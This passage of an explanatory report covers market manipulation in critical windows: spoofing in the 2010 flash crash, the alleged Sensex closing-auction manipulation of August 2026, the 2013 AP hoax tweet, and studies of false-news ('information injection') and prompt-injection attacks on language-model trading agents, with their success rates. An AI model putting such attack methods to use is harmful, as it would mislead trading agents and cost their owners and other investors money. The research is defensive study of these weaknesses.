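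Sarao's false orders could have earned him millions while having almost no effect on the crash. A spoofer can profit from a movement of one tick, and the E-mini fell by more than 200 ticks, so orders that lowered the price by a few ticks could have been profitable while contributing little to the fall. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a larger effect. Some programs might have reacted to imbalances deep in the order book by driving ordinary investors out of the market, and there is no way to test what would have happened without Sarao's orders.

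The judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

### A critical window that nobody planned

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, where parts interact in complicated ways and a fault in one quickly affects the others. The critical window on 6 May came from such interactions. The fund was trying to insure its shares, the fast traders were trying to limit their holdings, and nothing suggests that Sarao wanted a crash. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. By contrast,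 someone who wants to manipulate a closing price knows the critical moment in advance.

An attacker could still try to recognise such a window. The exchange published order sizes at the ten nearest prices on each side, so anyone could see that buyers were disappearing. It would have been harder to know that a large seller's program was using trading volume as its guide. This would have been useful to know because the program treated every trade as a sign of demand, including trades between people who both wanted to sell.

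The crash therefore doesn't directly measure how short a well-timed attack could be. Sarao's 2,000-contract orders are better evidence, since false information visible for two seconds was often enough to make others trade. Nobody has shown that a signal that short could set off a crash, but at 2:45 p.m., with so few buyers left, it would presumably have moved the price more than usual.

### Trading pauses and price limits

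The exchange's software stopped the fall with a safeguard called stop logic. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. At the time, the software paused E-mini trading whenever a chain of stop orders would have moved the price by more than 6 points. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction.

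The five-second pause, a long time for programs that react in milliseconds, interrupted the passing of contracts between fast traders, and the auction let buyers arrive together instead of one at a time as the price fell. During the recovery, large sellers still sold about 110,000 more contracts than they bought, an even larger amount than during the fall, but this time other investors bought just as many.

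Given this sequence, the pause probably helped, but a single case can't prove it. The earlier version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper recommends wider use of short pauses with coordinated reopening. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 index fund became increasingly late at about the time the crash began, so some traders saw old prices presented as current. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The delay may have frightened traders away, or it may only have been a result of the heavy trading.

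The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which in effect moved the commitment point. They did not cancel trades at prices closer to the 2:40 p.m. level, such as sales at half price.

The American rules of 2026 therefore cover individual shares as well. Under the Limit Up–Limit Down plan, which the SEC approved in 2012, exchanges block trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent during most of the day, so a share with an average price of $40 could not trade below $38, let alone at one cent. If the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

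The same limit would probably not have stopped the fall in the market as a whole. If a steady price starts to drop and loses 5 per cent at an even pace over three and a half minutes, its five-minute average drops by 1.75 per cent, so the price ends up only about 3.3 per cent below the average. A separate rule for general falls stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7 per cent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. Trading stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the market closes for the day. Futures exchanges coordinate their own limits with these levels. The main share indices fell 9 to 10 per cent below their opening level on 6 May 2010, so the 7 per cent rule would probably have applied.

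A pause forces investors who urgently need to sell or insure their holdings to wait, without knowing the price at which trading will resume. If people know how large a fall will trigger a pause, that can also make them sell sooner, for fear of being unable to sell later. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule.

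Neither kind of safeguard does much against a false order that lasts two seconds and moves the price by one tick, because a movement that small is well within every limit. The main defence is the law. The United States has explicitly banned spoofing in futures since July 2011, but honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so prosecutors have to prove that the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order. Proving this requires long records of the trader's behaviour. According to the CFTC, Sarao was still spoofing in April 2015, the month of his arrest.

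## The Sensex closing auction of 13 August 2026

A closing auction follows a published timetable, unlike the flash crash. On 13 August 2026, two firms allegedly used large orders to distort the closing auction for the Sensex, an index of 30 large Indian companies, while holding options whose value depended on the index.

The manipulated system was the exchange's software, which collects orders and calculates a price from them by a fixed formula rather than with AI. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, made the allegations in an interim order six days after the auction. It had not yet heard from the firms, and its findings are provisional.

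### What depends on the closing price

A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at that price. Sensex options settle in cash on the day they expire. A call pays one rupee for each point by which the index closes above the strike, and a put pays one rupee for each point it closes below.

For example, a call with a strike of 78,000 is worthless if the Sensex closes at 77,830 but pays 80 points if it closes at 78,080. Those closing values differ by only 0.3 per cent. Someone who owns the shares may hardly notice the difference and can wait for the price to return, but the closing price permanently fixes the option holder's payment.

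The critical window is therefore the period the rule uses to calculate the closing price. Until August 2026, India used the average price of all trades in the last 30 minutes, weighted by volume. SEBI's *Introduction of Closing Auction Session (CAS) in the Equity Cash Segment* (2026) set out the replacement, an auction for shares that have derivatives such as options and futures. An auction lets large investors trade at the closing price, which helps funds that track an index.

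### How the auction finds a price

The new rule took effect on 3 August 2026 with the following timetable.

1. The exchange calculates a reference price for each share from trades between 3:00 and 3:15 p.m., when ordinary trading in these shares stops.
2. From 3:20, traders enter orders within 3 per cent of the reference price. They may use limit orders, which name the worst price they will accept, or market orders, which accept any price. After 3:25 they may enter only limit orders and can no longer cancel market orders.
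3. Order entry lasts up to ten minutes and ends at a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30.
4. The exchange picks the price at which the most shares can change hands, and all the trades take place at that price.

Suppose a share has a reference price of 100 rupees. Buyers want 500 shares at up to 101 and 300 more at up to 100. Sellers offer 400 at 99 or above, 400 at 100 or above and 300 at 102 or above. At 100, 800 shares can change hands, more than at any other price, so the auction price is 100. If somebody adds an order to buy 1,000 shares at up to 103, the most that can change hands is 1,000 shares, and the lowest price at which that can happen is 102. The new buyer has raised the price by 2 per cent and pays 102 rupees a share, even though the order allowed up to 103.

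While traders enter orders, the exchange publishes the price that the auction would produce if it ended at that moment, along with the corresponding value of the index. In August, options continued to trade until 3:40. A large order could therefore affect both the final closing price and option prices in the meantime. SEBI accuses one firm of exploiting the effect on the closing price and the other of exploiting the effect on option prices.

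### SEBI's account of the ten minutes

The firms are Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, and Mansi Share and Stock Broking, a Mumbai broker trading for itself. The timetable below follows SEBI's order, which the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India, a smaller exchange, sent to its members as *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026). The reference value of the Sensex was 77,830.

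| Time (p.m.) | Indicative Sensex | Orders, according to SEBI |
|---|---|---|
| 3:20:41 to 3:20:43 | Rises 362 points to 78,023 | Copthall enters orders to buy all 30 shares, worth ₹666 million |
| 3:21:03 to 3:24:07 | Falls to 77,708 | Mansi enters large sell orders, many of them about 2.5 per cent below the reference price |
| 3:24:08 to 3:24:20 | Rises 133 points to 77,841 | Copthall enters buy orders worth another ₹1.27 billion |
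| 3:25:49 to 3:26:17 | Rises 405 points to 78,193 | Mansi cancels its sell orders, and Copthall adds buy orders worth ₹981 million |
| 3:26:21 | | Copthall cancels the orders it added seven seconds earlier |
| Between 3:28 and 3:30 | Final value 78,080 | Order entry ends |

Copthall's orders made up 99.91 per cent of the value of all limit orders to buy during the first rise, 96 per cent during the second and 85 per cent during the third. Its limit prices were almost exactly 3 per cent above the reference prices, the highest the rule allowed. Mansi cancelled its orders for 99 per cent of the shares it had offered to sell. SEBI does not allege that the firms worked together, and their orders pushed prices in opposite directions.

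SEBI attributes about 233 points of the third rise to Mansi's cancellations and 66 to Copthall's last orders, which leaves about 106 points for other causes. Near the start of the auction, the indicative index had dropped 451 points in three seconds, a larger move than any of the three rises. SEBI was still examining that drop and had not blamed anyone for it.

The rises of 2, 12 and 28 seconds show how fast the published price reacted; the firms' interference mostly lasted longer. Copthall left most of its first two sets of orders in place until the auction ended, for four to nine minutes. Mansi's orders stood for one to five minutes. Only Copthall's last set was brief, and because Copthall withdrew it before the auction ended, it did not count towards the final price.

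The auction was also small. Copthall bought shares worth ₹1.91 billion, 86.6 per cent of all Sensex share purchases in the auction at BSE, the Mumbai exchange that runs it. Total purchases were therefore about ₹2.2 billion, and these set the value of every Sensex option expiring that day.

### The alleged gains

Copthall held 123,400 calls and had sold the same number of puts at the same strikes. Together, a bought call and a sold put gain one rupee for every point the index rises and lose one for every point it falls. Copthall would therefore gain ₹123,400 for each point higher the Sensex closed.

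SEBI estimates that the Sensex would have closed at 77,840 without the alleged manipulation, based on that day's 0.16 per cent fall in the Nifty, the main index of the larger National Stock Exchange (NSE). The Sensex actually closed 240 points higher. At ₹123,400 per point, the alleged gain was ₹29.6 million, roughly $300,000. SEBI estimates that buying shares at the raised prices cost ₹5.7 million, so raising the close by 47 points would have covered the cost.

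Mansi mainly held puts, which gain when the index falls. SEBI says Mansi sold them while its own sell orders were holding the indicative index down, then immediately cancelled those orders. SEBI calculates the wrongful gain as ₹7.2 million, the full sale price of the puts Mansi held when order entry began, because they would have expired worthless with the index at 78,080. SEBI did not subtract a loss of ₹0.7 million on further puts that Mansi bought and sold during the same five minutes.

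### How strong the evidence is

Some of the behaviour that SEBI describes has ordinary explanations. In this kind of auction, a high limit mainly makes a purchase more certain, and the buyer still pays the common price. That could explain why Copthall offered 3 per cent above the reference price, although SEBI sees no economic reason for it. SEBI accepts that a high order price is not enough to show misconduct. A fund buying the index would also order the shares of all 30 companies at once.

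Copthall might have been buying at the close to replace the exposure to the index that it would lose when its options expired, which was equivalent to owning about ₹9.6 billion of shares. SEBI's figures show that it also bought about ₹10.3 billion of shares on the NSE that day. If it had bought the full ₹9.6 billion in the BSE auction, a higher close would have gained it nothing, because the extra cost of the shares would have cancelled the extra payout from the options. But it bought only about a fifth of that amount there, so raising BSE's prices was profitable whatever its original reason for buying. The seven-second order for ₹981 million of shares is harder to explain as an attempt to acquire them.

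The size of Copthall's gain depends on the estimated fair close of 77,840. That estimate is uncertain because two indices with different shares rarely move by exactly the same percentage. If the fair close was 77,900, for example, the gain falls to ₹22.2 million.

The sequence of Mansi's orders is stronger evidence against it than the calculation of its gain. Mansi entered sell orders for 1,265,000 shares, sold its puts and then cancelled all of those orders within about four seconds. The pattern resembles the spoofing that Navinder Sarao admitted. SEBI's figure of ₹7.2 million for Mansi's gain is less convincing because SEBI used a different closing value for each firm. It considers 77,840 the fair value when calculating Copthall's gain. At that value, the puts in Mansi's calculation would have paid ₹9.6 million at expiry, more than Mansi received for them. Mansi gained only in comparison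 with the actual close, which SEBI blames on Copthall. SEBI also gives two figures, 169,340 and 139,460, for the number of puts Mansi held at 3:20.

### The replies and what followed

SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, had said on 12 August, after only eight days of auctions, that the regulator had seen no manipulation in the new auction, according to VCCircle's *SEBI sees no manipulation in stock closing auction, chief says* (2026). His statement is consistent with the order, since the disputed trades took place the next day.

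SEBI gave the firms 21 days to respond. Copthall was likely to argue that any breach was technical and not manipulative, and was unlikely to appeal for the time being, according to unnamed people cited in Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026). On 9 September, Kochuveedan reported in *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (2026) that SEBI had let both firms resume trading after they deposited the sums it was claiming. Neither firm gave Kochuveedan a comment. Business Today's *Index manipulation case* (2026) also reported the deposits.

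The deposits do not settle the case, which SEBI was still investigating. A source told Kochuveedan that SEBI would issue a further order after studying the firms' replies. Under the interim order, the deposits end the general trading ban but not a separate ban on taking part in the closing auction.

SEBI argues that the auction makes manipulation easier to identify than the old average did. SEBI did identify suspects within six days, which is quick for a market investigation. However, the options had already settled by then, so the order could hold back the alleged profits but not change the closing price.

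### Jane Street and the earlier rule

In an interim order of July 2025, while the 30-minute average was still in force, SEBI similarly accused the American trading firm Jane Street of "extended marking the close". Marking the close normally means trading in the last moments of the day to influence the final price. SEBI alleged that Jane Street had traded an index's shares and futures heavily in one direction over a much longer period towards the end of expiry days, to benefit its larger positions in options.

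SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over about ₹48.4 billion (roughly $570 million), around 1,600 times Copthall's alleged gain. That sum covered many trading days and a second alleged pattern, in which Jane Street bought shares early in the day and sold them later.

Jane Street denied manipulating the market. It told its staff that the trading SEBI criticised was index arbitrage, buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. For example, if options imply a lower index value than the share prices do, a trader can sell the shares and use options to bet on a rise. This brings the two prices together, and the trader earns the difference whichever way the market moves.

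The dispute is partly about whether the two sides of Jane Street's trade were about equal, since in arbitrage they should roughly cancel out. SEBI argued that the firm's options positions were several times as large as its trades in shares and futures, so most of the options were a bet on the direction of the index. Copthall's case differs because its shares and options both gained from a rise, so arbitrage between them cannot explain the trades.

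Jane Street deposited the money and appealed. The appeal was still pending in late August 2026, and the firm was trying to get more documents from SEBI, Business Standard reported. So neither case has established that anyone manipulated a closing price.

### What averaging costs an attacker

The alleged manipulations in the two cases differ in length roughly as one would expect from the two pricing rules. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a settlement price that is averaged over T minutes by s points. If the attacker pushes the index up for only a fraction f of that time, the index has to be s/f points too high during the push.

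A higher push is more expensive for two reasons. The attacker has to buy more shares to hold the price up, and overpays by more on each one. If both grow in proportion to the height of the push, the cost per minute is k(s/f)², where k depends on how easily the market moves. Multiplying by the fT minutes of pushing gives

cost = kTs² / f.

The attack is cheapest when f = 1, with the attacker pushing gently for the whole period. Suppose holding an index 80 points too high for one minute costs ₹1 million.

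| Settlement rule and attack | Height of the push | Cost of raising settlement by 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute average, whole minute | 80 points | ₹1 million |
| 30-minute average, all 30 minutes | 80 points | ₹30 million |
| 30-minute average, last 5 minutes | 480 points | ₹180 million |
| 30-minute average, last minute | 2,400 points | ₹900 million |

Averaging makes every attack more expensive, especially short ones. It favours attackers with enough money to keep trading for a long time, as SEBI says Jane Street did.

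In the model, the price returns to normal as soon as the attacker stops buying, and each minute counts equally. India's average gives more weight to periods with more trading, so a short push moves it more if trading is heavy at the time. If trading were even, a rise of 405 points for 28 seconds would move a 30-minute average by about 6 points. If the attacker's orders made trading ten times as heavy during those seconds, the same rise would move the average by about 55 points.

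Averaging also inconveniences honest traders. Someone who holds shares to hedge an option cannot be sure of getting the settlement price by selling them all at once. They have to spread their sales over the half-hour and may still get a different average.

### What an auction and a random close add

An auction protects against manipulation by gathering orders in one place, so its protection depends on how many orders there are. In the example of the 100-rupee share, an attacker needs to buy at least 801 shares to raise the price to 102. If every other order were ten times as large, the attacker would need 8,001 shares and would overpay about ten times as much in total. According to VCCircle, Pandey said that mutual funds' share of participation had risen from 5 or 6 per cent on the first day to between 20 and 25 per cent. But on 13 August the auction at BSE was still small enough for a single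 buyer to dominate it.

A random closing time protects against orders that arrive at the last moment. If the auction always ended at exactly 3:30, an attacker could enter an order in the last two seconds and leave nobody time to respond. If the auction is equally likely to end at any moment in a two-minute period, an order that lasts two seconds has a 1.7 per cent chance of being in place when it ends. An order that would have raised the close by 240 points then raises it by 4 points on average.

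To be certain of affecting the price, the attacker has to leave the order in place for the full two minutes, which gives other traders time to sell at the raised price. A trader who places a false order without intending to buy has a 25 per cent chance of having to buy if the order stays in place for 30 seconds of that period.

The random close made little difference to either alleged method on 13 August. Copthall was prepared to buy most of the shares it ordered, so it did not need to cancel before the close. Mansi had already sold its puts and cancelled its orders almost two minutes before the random period began. If the rule had banned cancelling limit orders as well as market orders after 3:25, Mansi would have had to cancel about a minute earlier or risk selling ₹1.4 billion of shares. Such a ban would also prevent honest traders from correcting mistakes.

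### India's return to averaging

On 3 September, SEBI (2026) announced a review of how derivatives settle, after complaints about the use of the auction price. According to The Pioneer's *SEBI proposes changes to expiry-day settlement price methodology* (2026), SEBI's consultation paper cited "hyperactivity" in expiring index options during the auction and proposed two alternatives. One was the old 30-minute average. The other was an average of trades from both the last 30 minutes of ordinary trading and the auction, weighted by value.

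SEBI also proposed to stop publishing the indicative index during the auction but keep publishing the indicative prices of individual shares, according to Free Press Journal's *SEBI Proposes Changes To Closing Auction Session, Revises Derivatives Settlement Rules*. This would hinder people more than programs, which can quickly calculate the index from the prices of its 30 shares.

In October, SEBI decided to settle expiring derivatives at the old average from 7 December 2026. Under the new timetable, reported in IANS's *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement* (2026), the auction runs from 3:30 to 3:40 p.m. and expiring index options stop trading at 3:30. Moving the index during the auction can therefore no longer change what these options pay, and nobody can trade them while watching the indicative index. Analysts expect the change to bring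 traders back on expiry days, according to Business Standard's *Sebi's CAS changes may revive participation on expiry days* (2026).

The auction still sets the closing prices of shares, which mutual funds use to value their holdings, so it remains a critical window for anyone who can profit from those prices. Options on single shares still trade during the auction on expiry days, although their settlement no longer depends on it.

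The return to averaging may be temporary. VCCircle's *SEBI to partly reverse derivative settlement rules after pushback* (2026) reported that SEBI was likely to stop using the auction price for at least a year. SEBI's consultation paper suggested moving to the blended average later if enough people took part in the auction. On SEBI's figures for 13 August, Copthall's push cost 19 per cent of what it gained. Under a blended average, the same push would have lost money if the auction had made up less than 19 per cent of the combined trading. If the auction's share had been 10 per cent, the 240 points would have shrunk to 24, worth about ₹3 million to Copthall against a cost of ₹5.7 million.

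## False headlines and AI trading agents

On 23 April 2013, hackers moved the American share market with one false Twitter post, whereas the firms in the Sensex case allegedly needed orders worth billions of rupees to move a price. The hackers took over the account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion in market value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*.

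### Ten minutes in April 2013

The timetable below combines times from Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013), Carrier Management (2013), the Associated Press (2013) and Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:07:50 p.m. | The false post appears |
| 1:08:05 | The first high-frequency trading firms react |
| About 1:10 | The Dow Jones index has lost 143 points, or 1 per cent |
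| 1:11 | Dataminr, a firm that scans social media, warns its clients that hackers have probably taken over the account; prices are already recovering |
| 1:12 | AP states that the post is false |
| 1:18 | The Dow has recovered all its losses |

The lie was unusually easy to check. Dataminr based its warning on a post by a reporter who was in the White House basement at the time. A false story posted overnight about a company's chief executive might go uncorrected for hours.

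It isn't clear whether people or programs sold first. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that people probably did, because trading programs usually react within milliseconds and the fast firms took 15 seconds to react. Dawn reported that the trader Joe Saluzzi thought programs may have sold in response to the post itself. Many programs of the time only counted positive and negative words and were far simpler than the language models traders use in 2026.

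Once prices were falling, automatic sales and withdrawn buy orders deepened the fall, much as in the flash crash of 2010. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that people shared the post about 4,000 times in less than a minute, and argues that one post could not have had this effect without such sharing and without investors' trust in AP.

### Who could have lost money

The $136 billion was a temporary fall in the value of shares, most of which did not change hands. Investors who kept their shares through those ten minutes lost nothing.

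The likely losers were people who sold during the fall, including those with stop orders. Suppose an investor owns 1,000 shares priced at $100 and has told a broker to sell if the price drops to $99.20. The price reaches that level, the broker sells at $99.10, and ten minutes later the price is back at $100. Buying the shares back would cost $900 more than the sale brought in, and whoever bought them at $99.10 has gained that amount. Risk Management's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) describes a similar loss in the 2010 crash, when an investor reportedly lost $17,000 by selling Procter & Gamble shares as they fell.

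Estimates of the damage in 2013 are guesses. Hunsader expected many small losses among mutual funds and other slow traders, while the founder of the broker Ditto Trade told Dawn that the post had probably cost some people millions of dollars. Each seller's commitment point was the moment the sale went through, so AP's correction came too late for anyone who had sold by 1:10. Today's market-wide trading pauses would not have helped either, because they start only when the market falls 7 per cent.

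An attacker may not need a famous account. In April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch market regulator AFM, the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent within minutes, then fell back before the White House denied the rumour. The AFM presents the episode as a warning about trading models that read social media, but does not say how much of the trading came from such models.

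### An attacker who can only post

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how a trading agent built on a language model reacts to invented news. They call feeding an agent such news *information injection*. Unlike prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, information injection presents a false claim without any instructions. It can work because the agent's task is to act on news.

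Their main agent consists of 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each stock, it receives the latest prices, standard indicators calculated from them, its current holding, the money available and the day's news. Its instructions are to follow trends. It replies with "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares.

The attacker can only post text on a public channel that the agent's news feed collects. They don't know which model the agent uses or what its instructions say, and unlike the hackers in 2013, they cannot break into a news agency.

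Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision on the genuine information. They then added one false item and ran the agent again, usually ten times. The attack success rate is the percentage of these runs in which the action or the number of shares differed from the original decision. Because language models can vary their answers by chance, the researchers also ran the agent 150 times without any false item, and its decision never changed. The study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil.

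| What the attacker added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A false event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of market indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, presented as sufficient | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about investors' mood | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| **Injected instructions** | **13.8%** |

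About 95 per cent of the successes changed the action itself, for example from holding to selling. The gap between the last two rows is slightly too large, because a quarter of the injected instructions told the agent to misuse tools it did not have. The other instructions succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

Two false reports of about 30 words each changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One was about the chief executive's arrest, and the other was about the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as low as 78 per cent.

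The arrest report's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when Wang and Saxena removed either its source or its signs of urgency, although it still reported the arrest. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and not to evidence. This is plausible, but they tested each wording on a single stock in five runs. One of the phrases they removed mentioned a trading halt, which is a fact about the market as well as a sign of credibility.

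The agent could not have checked the claim because it had no tools and saw only what the researchers gave it. It did check which company a report was about, and success fell to 7 per cent when a report named a different company from the one the agent was trading. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not change the success rate of the strongest reports, but none of those headlines contradicted them. An agent that can search the web might find that no other outlet mentions the arrest. Wang and Saxena did not test such an agent, so their results probably overstate the danger to agents that search.

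### The agent's next decision as a critical window

How well a false item worked depended strongly on what the agent was about to do.

| False item | Agent about to hold (10 stocks) | Agent about to buy (5 stocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake indicator panel | 91% | 12% |
| False event | 69% | 100% |

A fake panel can change an agent's decision more easily when the genuine indicators give no clear reason to trade than when they already favour buying. Wang and Saxena give the example of a panel suggesting that the price will rise. An agent that was already going to buy will usually still buy after reading it, and the study counts that as a failed attack. Part of the gap between 91 and 12 per cent therefore comes from the definition of success, and a panel predicting a fall might have done better against an agent about to buy.

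Reports of an arrest have the opposite pattern. They give an agent that is about to buy a strong reason to stop, but they may not change the decision of an agent that owns no shares and plans to hold. In a separate test, agents that already owned the stock never changed their decision. They had planned to sell before they read the false news, so this isn't evidence that they recognized it as false.

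The agent's state changes as prices move. It was going to hold Tesla and Amazon on the date of the main test, but on the date of another test it was going to buy both. The same post could therefore fail on one day and succeed on another, so the attacker has a reason to wait.

Suppose the measured rates apply to an agent that is about to hold on one day in five and about to buy on the other four. A fake panel posted on a random day succeeds 28 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent on a day when the agent is about to hold. If the agent is about to hold on two days in three, a panel posted on a random day succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Waiting for the vulnerable state helps most when that state is rare, as in the cases of the false satellite signals and the self-driving software.

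An outsider cannot see what the agent is about to do. Someone who knew that it follows trends could make a good guess from public prices, but Wang and Saxena acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than they assume their basic attacker has. The figures also come from different stocks on a single day. The five stocks the agent was about to buy may have differed from the other ten in ways unrelated to its plans, such as how familiar the model was with the company.

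The attack's success also depends on the owner's settings. Wang and Saxena tested the agent on five stocks in aggressive, medium and conservative modes, and the attack's average success rate was 70, 55 and 28 per cent respectively. In conservative mode, the rate was zero for the three stocks the agent was going to hold, but still 70 per cent for the two it was going to buy. This mode made the agent less likely to start a trade, but no less likely to cancel a planned one because of a false headline.

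### From one account to a market

Despite the paper's title, the experiments measure only individual decisions and the value of individual accounts. They could not have produced a crash, because the simulated orders had no effect on prices.

In a replay of two months of real prices, each false item that encouraged buying made the agent trade about $16,000 of stock, out of the $20,000 it could spend. The attacker chose the trade, but whether the owner lost money on it depended on later prices. The financial result of a single trade was small and mostly chance, leaving the account an average of $30 better off after false good news and $125 better off after false bad news. Repeating the attack throughout the two months had larger effects, but in no consistent direction. False good news raised the account's final value by $1,309 on average because the market happened to rise, and false bad news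 lowered it by $309.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov measured a larger loss from a short attack. They altered a single day's headlines with lookalike characters and hidden text, which lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points, according to Wang and Saxena. The system combined a language model's analysis of the news with a separate price forecast.

Wang and Saxena argue that the market is at risk because thousands of agents may read the same post and trade in the same direction within seconds. They also suggest that a post late in the day could distort closing prices. They don't know how many agents it would take to cause a crash. The fund that sold heavily before the flash crash had a $4.1 billion selling program, and matching it would take about 256,000 agents trading $16,000 each. Far fewer could disturb the share price of a small company whose shares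 are rarely traded.

Wang and Saxena's results give a reason to doubt that all the agents would react alike. If a false report works on an agent about to buy but often fails on one about to hold, agents with different holdings and settings will react differently to the same post. That would weaken the post's effect but not remove it, because Wang and Saxena also found that strong false reports worked on models from three companies.

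### Larger models, debates and hierarchies

A more capable model might spot a false headline, so Wang and Saxena replayed five strong attacks on five stocks with two larger OpenAI models.

| Model | False event | Fake indicator panel | Several false sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

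GPT-4o could compare the fake panel with the genuine indicators it was given, but none of its information contradicted the arrest. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, often acted on the false events for the three stocks it owned and ignored them for the other two. These percentages are rough because there were only five stocks and three runs for each.

The way the researchers presented the false item could also make a model look safer than it was. In most tests they placed it under a label that marked it as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by Anthropic, never changed its decision. When the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, Claude changed its decision 46 per cent of the time. The other three models in this test, two from OpenAI and one from Google, changed theirs in 60 to 72 per cent of runs.

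All six models in the study are older than the best ones available in December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and GPT-5 from 2025. Wang and Saxena reasonably chose mostly cheap, fast models, because a private investor would run the agent many times a day and news loses its value quickly. But cheap models also improve, so the exact percentages may already be out of date. Unverifiable claims will probably remain a problem for longer, because even a better model cannot tell from the words alone whether an arrest took place.

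The researchers connected several agents in three arrangements, each ending with the same trader, and tried them on eight stocks. The agents did better or worse depending on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Debate: three analysts exchange views twice, and the trader reads everything | 74% |
| Chain: a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader | 28% |
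| Star: three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which advises the trader | 9% |

In the debate setup, the analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion. In the star setup, the aggregator weighed the story against separate assessments of the company and its share price, then sent the trader a cautious summary. This stopped the trade, but the system did not detect that the story was false. The story still appeared in at least one agent's written output in every run.

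A team that rarely trades would also score well on this test. Wang and Saxena therefore compared each team with its own decisions on genuine news. The star team's rate stayed at about 10 per cent, while the debate team's rose to 84 per cent. But the genuine news was ordinary, and nobody tested how the star team reacts to a true report of an arrest. It will presumably ignore a true report too if the wording is the same as in the false one.

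Ignoring true news can cost more than believing false news. Wang and Saxena cite research in which the sudden departure of a finance chief lowers a company's share price by about 6 per cent. Suppose an agent can avoid that whole fall by selling at once. If the report is false, it sells 1 per cent too low and later buys back at the old price. Let q be the probability that the report is false. Selling at once is then the better choice as long as

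6 × (1 − q) > 1 × q,

which holds whenever q is below 6/7, or about 86 per cent. An agent could sensibly sell on a report that it considered probably false. Each owner gains from the quick reaction on average, and if many agents sell for the same reason, they create the sudden fall that hurts other sellers.

Waiting for a second, independent source would have prevented most of the mistaken sales in 2013, but it would also have delayed the reaction to every true report. Wang and Saxena suggest a compromise, which they have not tested, that limits how far one unconfirmed item can change an agent's holdings. This would reduce the loss from a false report even if the agent treated the report as certainly true. With a limit of 10 per cent of its $20,000, the agent would trade $2,000 instead of $16,000. If the price then moved against it by 1 per cent, it would lose $20 instead of $160.

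### Damage over a month of trading

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) followed whole trading runs, which can show what happens when an agent builds later trades on an earlier mistake, as a single decision cannot. They gave agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of prices for about 100 large American stocks, without trading fees. One agent chose which tools to use and when, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

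| Agent and interference | Return without interference | Return with interference |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible agent, false news | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Flexible agent, forged record of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% |
| Fixed-sequence agent, forged record of past trades | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Flexible agent, false report of its holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Fixed-sequence agent, false report of its holdings | 0.91% | −61.02% |

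False news cost the flexible agent about $317 compared with genuine news. The agent invested up to 80 per cent of its money in one stock when the news was genuine, and it kept making equally concentrated bets when the news was false.

Yan and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that the fixed-sequence agent is fairly resistant to false news. They base it on the agent still returning 5.83 per cent with false news, but they report no run of that agent with genuine news. In their other experiments it returned only about 1 per cent without interference, and against that baseline false news would have increased its return.

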